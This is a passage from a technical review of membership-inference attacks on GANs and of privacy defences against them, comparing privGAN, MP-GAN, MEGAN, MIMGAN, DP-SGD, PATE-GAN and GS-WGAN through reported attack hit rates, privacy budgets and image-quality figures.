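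An audit should also test distorted images, because the discriminator rarely trained on clean ones. An attacker could distort each candidate in many ways, as the training program did, and average the scores. This might reveal a small difference that is hard to see in one score.

### privGAN: several generators that must look alike

*PrivGAN*, the defence that Mukherjee and colleagues proposed, tries to stop generators from learning anything peculiar to their own training examples. It works as follows:

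1. Split the training set at random into N equal parts.
2. Train a separate generator and discriminator on each part.
3. Train one more network, the *privacy discriminator*, to tell which generator made a given synthetic example.
4. Penalise each generator when the privacy discriminator identifies its samples.

Suppose that N is 2 and the first generator starts copying a face from its part. The second generator has never received any signal about that face, so the copy reveals where it came from. To avoid the penalty, both generators have to produce the kinds of faces that either part could have taught them. For generator i, the penalty is

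λ E[log Dᵢᵖ(Gᵢ(z))]

where Dᵢᵖ is the probability that the privacy discriminator gives to the correct generator and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69. The generator lowers its loss, so it prefers the second.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, when the parts of the real data would have identical distributions, the best generators would be the same as in an ordinary GAN. They also show that with finite data, the penalty limits how far the generators' distributions can differ. In practice, they train the privacy discriminator for 50 epochs to tell the parts apart, then freeze it for another 100 while the generators' training catches up.

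They attacked privGAN by giving each candidate its highest score from any of the discriminators and applying the top-n rule. The table shows the hit rates for N = 2, where guessing gives 10%. The last column is the total variation distance between the scores of members and non-members, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical:

| Data | Ordinary GAN | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Distance at λ = 10 |
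|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.7% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% | 0.16 |
| Faces | 72.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% | 0.24 |

More parts gave more protection on CIFAR-10, where the hit rate at λ = 1 fell from 42.4% with two pairs to 10.1% with eight.

On faces at λ = 10, the hit rate is slightly below guessing, but the distance of 0.26 means that a different rule, applied to one discriminator's scores, could have a true positive rate 26 percentage points above its false positive rate. Members may have scored lower than non-members, or clustered in the middle of the range, where a rule that picks the highest scores would miss them. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the distance, since a differentially private GAN had a distance of only 0.04 on the same faces.

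The theory also has a gap. For any fixed generators, the best discriminator for each part of the data has the same formula as in an ordinary GAN, so it still gains by scoring its own training examples near 1. Mukherjee and colleagues expect that preventing the generators from memorising will also keep the discriminators from memorising. Ha and colleagues argue that this indirect effect is marginal, and that splitting the data worsens the problem because each discriminator has fewer examples to memorise.

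Image quality fell as λ rose, and some classes became overrepresented. A classifier trained on the synthetic images lost almost no accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at λ = 0.1 or 1, but it lost more at λ = 10.

### MP-GAN: training against a membership attacker

Ha and colleagues address the discriminator directly in their own defence, MP-GAN. They set aside about a tenth of the data as a reference set and add a network M that tries to tell training images from reference images. M's input is not the final score but the output of one of the discriminator's hidden layers, written Q(x). M is trained to increase

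E_ref[log(1 − M(Q(x)))] + α E_train[log M(Q(x))] + (1 − α) E_synth[log M(Q(x))]

while the discriminator and generator are trained to decrease it, with weight λ, alongside their usual objectives. The reference images update only M. If a hidden unit responds strongly to one patient's scan but to nothing in the reference set, M can use that response, so the discriminator comes under pressure to remove it.

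M treats synthetic images as members, which gives the generator a direct role in the adversarial training. Setting α to 1 excludes these images from M's members, and this produced the least useful synthetic images. The best setting was α = 0.25.

In one experiment, Ha and colleagues added a small white square to every training digit but not to the reference digits, and the generator almost never drew the square. On celebrity faces, the generator's closest reconstructions of training photographs also lost glasses, wrinkles and bandanas. That protects the people who have these features, but it could make synthetic data less useful for studying them.

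At λ = 10, with 200 training images and 20 reference images, three attacks did no better than guessing. One used the discriminator's score, another its hidden layers, and the third the generator's ability to reproduce a candidate. At epoch 200 on MNIST, the score attack was right more than 70% of the time against every other GAN in the comparison, including privGAN and PAR-GAN, which trains one generator against several discriminators on separate parts of the data.

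This was a hard test for privGAN because each of its discriminators had only a fraction of 220 images, so the result may not apply to larger datasets. MP-GAN was also limited by the small sample, since M learns what a non-member looks like only from the reference set, which had only 20 digits. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect training would not guarantee that members would produce the same responses as real images outside both sets. Their theoretical argument also covers only the chosen hidden layer and those after it, so earlier layers might still reveal membership to an attacker who has the weights.

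### Two changes to the generator's loss

Shateri and colleagues proposed two defences that need neither separate parts nor a reference set. The first, *MEGAN* (maximum entropy GAN), leaves the discriminator's loss alone. Its generator no longer tries to make synthetic images score as high as possible, but to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible. It maximises the average of

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

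where p is the score of a synthetic image. H is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9, so the generator gains nothing by pushing a score beyond 0.5. In an ideal GAN the result is the same as before, since every score ends at 0.5 when the generator matches the data.

The second, *MIMGAN* (mutual information minimisation GAN), adds a network that takes a synthetic image and predicts a training image paired with it. Good predictions add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the generator's loss. The penalty is meant to stop synthetic images from carrying information about training images, but the pairs are random, so a synthetic image doesn't indicate which training image it is paired with. The best predictor would therefore ignore the synthetic image and predict the average training image. Any benefit probably comes from the predictor's imperfections, which disturb the generator's training, rather than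 from the intended mechanism.

MIMGAN still weakened the attack. The table compares the defences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with guessing again at 10%. "Usefulness" is a classifier's accuracy, which Shateri and colleagues describe here as that of a classifier trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones:

| Model | Hit rate, MNIST | Usefulness, MNIST | Hit rate, Fashion-MNIST | Usefulness, Fashion-MNIST | Parameters |
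|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.2% | 96.9% | 44.5% | 81.0% | 4.7 million |
| MEGAN | 12.1% | 94.2% | 12.2% | 77.2% | 4.7 million |
| MIMGAN, λ = 100 | 13.0% | 93.0% | 11.4% | 77.7% | 9.7 million |
| privGAN, λ = 10 | 12.2% | 77.5% | 13.0% | 67.1% | 9.5 million |

MEGAN appears to offer the best trade-off in this comparison, which uses privGAN at the setting that harms its images most. In the original privGAN tests, λ = 1 had already cut the hit rate on MNIST to 12.0% with almost no loss of usefulness.

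Shateri and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where guessing gives a hit rate of 20%. The hit rate fell from 36.4% to 21.2% with MEGAN and to 21.8% with MIMGAN. In that test, MEGAN's discriminator had smaller layers than the ordinary GAN's, which may have reduced memorisation. In the table above, MEGAN and the ordinary GAN have the same number of parameters, so network size is less likely to explain MEGAN's results there.

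MEGAN pulled the scores of both members and non-members towards 0.5, while MIMGAN spread them out. In a separate MNIST test of MIMGAN, the train-test gap rose from 0.03 to 0.04, but the hit rate fell from 31.9% to 11.3% because the wider distributions overlapped more.

### What the tests could have missed

A wide spread of scores may not stop a calibrated attack. Suppose logits vary between images with a standard deviation of 3, because some images are easier than others, but a single image's logit varies by only 0.3 between training runs. If training on an image raises its logit by 0.6, the members' average is only a fifth of a standard deviation above the non-members', and ranking the raw scores gives an AUC of 0.56. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.995, which suggests almost complete protection.

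An attacker who knows each image's usual logit can subtract it. The same increase of 0.6 is then two standard deviations, the AUC is 0.92, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attack identifies about 14% of members instead of 0.2%. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates the usual logit from shadow models. The total variation distance, 0.08 in this example, does not capture this risk because it limits only attacks that use the raw score alone, although both Mukherjee and colleagues and Shateri and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on attacks of this kind. MIMGAN's distance on MNIST was 0.09, so its results are compatible with a leak of this size.

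A hit rate close to guessing can also hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are members, and a defence makes 980 of them score like non-members, but the other 20 have unusual scans and still score above every non-member. The top-n rule would have a hit rate of about 11.6%, close to what MEGAN and MIMGAN left on MNIST, yet an attacker could name those 20 people without error. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, note that even models that do not overfit can leak information about a small subset of their training data.

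For this reason, researchers now give more weight to the TPR at a low FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new membership attack, uses it as a main measure and the AUC only as a supplement. The main results for privGAN, MP-GAN, MEGAN and MIMGAN are hit rates, accuracies and distances between distributions, which cannot rule out either of the leaks in these examples.

Particular features can remain exposed too. In *Attribute-Based Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses on GANs*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attacked StyleGAN's generator through facial attributes such as hair, nose or beard, and found that some revealed far more about membership than others. Their defence attacks each attribute, edits the exposed ones in generated images, and fine-tunes the model on the edited images. But their main tests took members and non-members from different photograph collections, so the attack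 may partly have detected which collection a face came from.

A low attack score is little evidence that a defence works unless the same attack succeeds without the defence. Chow and colleagues found that the ranking attack did no better than chance on MuseGAN, which had no defence. If they had added dropout first, dropout would have appeared to work. Another attack, which decides which of two groups of samples the model trained on, was right every time on the same models. With only one model of each kind, that could reflect a chance difference between the groups, but it shows that one failed attack can establish little.

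The retests of privGAN from 2022 and 2023 both come from teams with a rival defence, and neither used LiRA. A stronger test would train shadow GANs with the defence switched on, as an attacker who knew the design would, and compare each candidate's score with its scores from those models. Another test, specific to privGAN, takes less compute and compares the discriminators' scores with each other. With two generator-discriminator pairs, each member was in the training set of exactly one discriminator, so the other discriminator indicates how the photograph would score if it had not been used in training. If the logits are 3.0 and 1.8, the difference suggests membership, whereas an unseen photograph should score about the same on both. Mukherjee and colleagues tried the highest score and the average, but report no attack based on the difference. They advise developers who share the model to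 consider releasing only one pair or a random subset, and releasing just one would block this comparison.

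## Differential privacy and which networks can be released

*Differential privacy* (DP) limits every attack on a released model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing a defence shows only how well it resists the attacks that someone has tried. Some private training methods also protect the discriminator, while others protect only the generator and leave the discriminator as revealing as before.

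### The guarantee and the limit it puts on attacks

DP is a property of a training procedure that uses randomness. Take two training sets, X and X′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The output is whatever the developer releases, such as a network's weights. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

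A membership attack takes the output and calls a given record a member or a non-member. Let S be the set of all outputs for which the attack calls it a member. The probability that the output falls in S is the TPR if the record was in the training set, and the FPR if it was not. Substituting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Leaving δ aside, an attack with an FPR of 1% can detect at most 2.7% of members, and one with an FPR of 0.1% can detect at most 0.27%. Swapping X and X′ gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ. Together, the two limits cap an attack's balanced accuracy at 73%. If one candidate in ten is a member, a flag can raise the probability that a candidate is a member from 10% to at most 23%. In the example of young people with HIV in Ottawa, a flag could raise that probability from 0.31% to at most 0.84%.

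The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At an FPR of 0.1%, the limit on the TPR is 15% for ε = 5 and above 99.99% for ε = 10. A model with ε = 10 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack.

The choice of δ matters too. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would expose one person on average. In *DPImageBench*, a comparison of private image generators, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore require δ to be well below 1/N for N images, and point out that many papers use 10⁻⁵ whatever the size of the dataset.

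Differential privacy protects single records, not facts about a population. If every training image shows a diseased retina and every other candidate image shows a healthy one, an attack could separate the two groups without violating the guarantee. If a person has ten photographs in the training set, an ε of 1 for each photograph allows an ε of up to 10 for all ten.

### Training the discriminator privately

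The usual method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), which developers apply to the discriminator alone. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, set out the procedure:

1. Include each real example in the batch with a small probability q, and generate a batch of synthetic examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the discriminator's loss for each example separately, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
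3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the number of examples and update the discriminator's weights.
5. After a chosen number of discriminator updates, update the generator in the ordinary way, with no clipping or noise.
6. At the end, compute ε from q, σ, δ and the number of discriminator updates.

Clipping with C = 1 shortens a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8), so one record can move the sum by at most 1. With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the most one record can contribute, but a direction that many examples share can still be larger than the noise.

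In the basic MNIST experiment, each of the 60,000 digits had about a 0.2% chance of entering any one batch, which further hides its influence. A privacy budget of ε = 10 allowed 450,000 discriminator updates, or about 960 passes through the data. Discriminators trained without differential privacy have memorised their training sets in far fewer passes.

Bie and colleagues also had to remove batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each example's values using the rest of the batch. With it, one record could influence the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient separately would no longer limit that record's effect. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), a survey, describes a different version of private GAN training that bounds the gradients by clipping the discriminator's weights, and another that clips the gradients from real and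 synthetic data separately.

#### Why the guarantee also covers the generator

DP still holds after any further calculation that does not use the private data again, a property called *post-processing*. Let f be any function of the discriminator's weights w. The result f(w) falls in a set S exactly when w falls in the set of all weights that f maps to S. The definition of DP already limits the probability that w falls in that set, so the same ε and δ apply to f(w). Training the generator is one such function because its updates use only random noise and the discriminator's weights, so the generator has the same guarantee.

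The differential privacy guarantee also covers every score, label and gradient that an attacker could obtain by querying the discriminator, however many queries they make. *Private Post-GAN Boosting* (2020) notes that the guarantee covers the whole sequence of discriminators produced during training, and therefore the whole sequence of generators. Copies left in a training folder are all covered by the same privacy budget. Without that protection, they could show an attacker whose scores rose over time.

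Other calculations on the real data need their own protection. Bie and colleagues wanted to adjust the training schedule according to the discriminator's accuracy, so they measured it on synthetic examples, because measuring it on real ones would have used some of the privacy budget. A developer who started from a discriminator trained on the same records without differential privacy would lose the guarantee entirely.

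### Which networks each design protects

*PATE-GAN*, published in 2019, adds noise to votes instead of gradients. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) describe the method in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*. The developer splits the data into k separate parts and trains a *teacher* discriminator on each, without privacy protection. The generator produces samples, and every teacher votes "real" or "fake" on each one. The program adds random noise to the two vote counts and gives the sample the label with the higher noisy count. A *student* discriminator trains only on these samples and their noisy labels, and the generator trains against the student.

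Each record is in only one teacher's share of the data, so removing it can change at most one vote on a sample. If 70 of 100 teachers vote "real", the count without that record would still be between 69 and 71, and modest noise hides the difference. The student never receives a real example, so the guarantee covers the student and the generator, but not the teachers. Each teacher is an ordinary discriminator trained on only a fraction of the data, which makes memorisation more likely.

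Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, protect even less of the system. They reason that developers publish only the generator, so noise in the discriminator's training is wasted. The chain rule splits the generator's gradient into two factors:

generator's gradient = (change in score per pixel) × (change in pixels per generator weight)

Only the first factor, the gradient passed to the generator, depends on private data. GS-WGAN clips this gradient to a maximum length of 1 and adds noise before the generator receives it. The discriminator is a Wasserstein critic, and its training keeps the gradient's length close to 1, so clipping removes little. The researchers observed lengths of about 12 with standard losses, so the same clipping would remove much more.

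The discriminators train without noise and may pre-train on the private data. To reduce the privacy loss, the researchers divide the dataset among many discriminators and use a randomly chosen one for each generator update. They found that giving each discriminator a thousandth of the data worked well, which for MNIST is 60 digits. Chen and colleagues' earlier tests on medical records suggest that a discriminator trained on so few examples would reveal nearly all of them, whatever ε the developer reports for the generator.

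| Design | Where the noise goes | Covered by the guarantee | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the discriminator | Discriminator's weight updates | Generator and discriminator | – |
| PATE-GAN | Teachers' votes | Generator and student | Teachers |
| GS-WGAN | Gradient sent to the generator | Generator | All discriminators |

A developer who wants others to fine-tune a GAN has to publish its discriminator, and so needs to train it with DP-SGD or use PATE-GAN and publish the student discriminator. With GS-WGAN, the developer has to keep every copy of the discriminators secret, including backups.

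GS-WGAN does have an advantage in joint training, because each participant keeps its discriminator local and adds noise to the gradients before sending them. In principle, the privacy budget therefore limits what even a dishonest server can learn. But in the researchers' test of this arrangement, ε was 599, which gives practically no privacy guarantee.

### Errors in published code

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the code implements the algorithm correctly. Ganev and colleagues examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by members of the original team. They found 19 privacy violations, and every implementation leaked more than its stated ε allowed.

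Two of the six, the first code released with the paper and a version from the Alan Turing Institute, have no teachers or student. They train a single discriminator on all the data and don't track the privacy budget. Anyone who published that discriminator believing it was a protected student would be publishing an ordinary, unprotected one. Five of the six also read each column's range directly from the data. In a table of patients, the highest age or income may belong to one identifiable person.

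To detect leaks, Ganev and colleagues rearranged the limit on attacks. They trained a model repeatedly, with and without one target record, measured how often an attack guessed right, and computed

ε_emp = log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

They also used the matching formula from the second limit and took the larger result. If an attack has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 5%, ε_emp is log 8, about 2.1, so a program claimed to guarantee ε = 1 does not. They used cautious estimates of both error rates so that chance alone would rarely produce a false alarm.

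Such an audit can show that a privacy guarantee fails, but passing it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. Even an attack that made no errors in 1,000 runs of each kind would show only that ε is at least about 6, because its true error rates could be as high as 0.3%. An imperfect attack would establish a weaker bound.

### Early measurements of the cost

Hayes and colleagues tested a private DCGAN on the ten people with the most photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, with δ = 10⁻⁴. This version added noise inside the discriminator as it computed each score, rather than to clipped gradients. After 500 epochs, their ranking attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5, but its hit rate reached 85% at ε = 28.3. The images were very bad at every ε below 10, and no setting in this experiment gave both protection and recognisable faces.

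In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen and colleagues looked for the most noise that still gave good images. They trained PGGAN on CelebA with DP-SGD and a clipping length of 1, and had to reduce the noise scale σ to 0.0001, which gave an ε above 10¹⁰. Training took ten times as long, and image quality still fell. They left out their other GANs because private training always made the images unacceptable.

Even so, their attacks on the generator became less successful at every level of access, but still did better than guessing. Clipping may explain part of this, since it keeps an unusual photograph from changing the weights much more than the others do. An attacker who sees only the finished generator also has far less information than the theory assumes.

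That drop was measured only against particular attacks, and a stronger one might recover what these missed. With ε above 10¹⁰, the formal limit rules out practically no attack. A clipped gradient could be 10,000 times as large as the noise in any coordinate, so someone who saw one update and knew the other examples in the batch could detect a record almost with certainty. Chen and colleagues also did not report how the defence affected an attack on the discriminator's scores, which had revealed much more than the generator when no defence was used.

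*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (2026) finds that attacks on synthetic data often succeed far less than worst-case privacy accounting suggests, and proposes tighter estimates of what such attackers can learn. Those estimates assume that the attacker has only the samples, so they do not apply if a developer also publishes the discriminator.

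### Why private GANs improved

Bie and colleagues showed that much of the poor image quality came from bad training schedules. DP-SGD adds noise to the discriminator's updates but not to the generator's, so the discriminator falls behind. In an ordinary MNIST run, its accuracy on held-out examples settled at around 60%. With private training and one discriminator update per generator update, it immediately dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and never recovered, so the generator could not learn much from it.

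To remedy this, they updated the discriminator more often before each generator update. At ε = 10, going from one discriminator update to 50 improved the FID on MNIST from 205.3 to 18.5. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the number of noisy updates on real data stayed the same and only the number of generator updates fell.

The ratio can be too low or too high, though. At 10 discriminator updates per generator update, the best images came early, when ε had reached only about 2.85, and later the generator produced near-identical 6s and 7s. At 200, the privacy budget ran out before the generator had learned enough. Larger batches and a ratio that rises when the discriminator's accuracy drops lowered the FID to 12.8, compared with 3.4 for the same GAN without privacy.

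The table compares this recipe with other private methods on MNIST, using figures that Bie and colleagues collected. Accuracy is that of a classifier trained on synthetic digits and tested on real ones:

| Method | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | 253.6 | 67% | 231.5 | 42% |
| GS-WGAN | 61.3 | 80% | 489.8 | 14% |
| DP-SGD, improved recipe | 12.8 | 95% | 52.6 | 81% |
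| Private diffusion model | 5.0 | 97% | 23.4 | 95% |

The figures for the older GANs come from several teams, who probably tuned them less. PATE-GAN's FID is slightly worse at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, although ε = 10 requires less noise, so small differences mean little. But the improved recipe's lead is large, and it undermines the main argument for GS-WGAN, because protecting the discriminator no longer seems to produce worse images than leaving it unprotected.

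This method also appears to work against real attacks. Sebag and colleagues used it and found that their attack on the discriminator's logits performed close to random guessing at ε = 10.

Photographs of faces remain much harder to generate privately than digits. On CelebA images of only 32 by 32 pixels, the improved recipe had an FID of 170.8 at ε = 10, compared with 30.0 without privacy. A private diffusion model reached 21.1.

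### Private image generation in 2025 and 2026

Research has since moved towards diffusion models. Gong and colleagues' comparison of twelve private generators included every diffusion method they considered sound, but left out some GANs as no longer competitive. They also found that many papers overstate how useful private images are, because researchers choose the best classifier by testing it on the private test set, which violates DP. Choosing the classifier without violating DP lowered accuracy at ε = 1 by 1.3% to 4.5% on average.

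Some methods in the comparison have no discriminator. DP-MERF computes a statistical summary of the private images, adds noise to it, and trains a generator to match the noisy summary. Methods that add noise to compact quantities like this did better than DP-SGD at very small privacy budgets such as ε = 0.2, where adding noise to every weight update harms the results most.

The newest methods start with a model trained on public images and use the private ones only for fine-tuning. *DP-SAPF* (2026) applies DP-SGD to a selected part of such a model's parameters. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) also warms up its image generator before training it on the private images with DP-SGD. Public images don't always help. According to Gong and colleagues, the benefit depends heavily on how closely the public images resemble the private ones, which could be a problem for unusual medical scans.

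Private GANs are still used for tabular data. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes DPGAN, a 2018 design that trains a Wasserstein discriminator privately and relies on post-processing to protect the generator. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, reports that developers still apply DP mainly to the discriminator because it handles the real data directly.

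The guide also describes a method that uses a private GAN only to compare datasets. It converts private and public images into the features of an existing generator, then trains a small GAN with DP-SGD to estimate the density ratio between the two sets. An ordinary discriminator trained for this task could memorise the private images, but DP-SGD limits how much the discriminator's estimates can reveal about any one of them.
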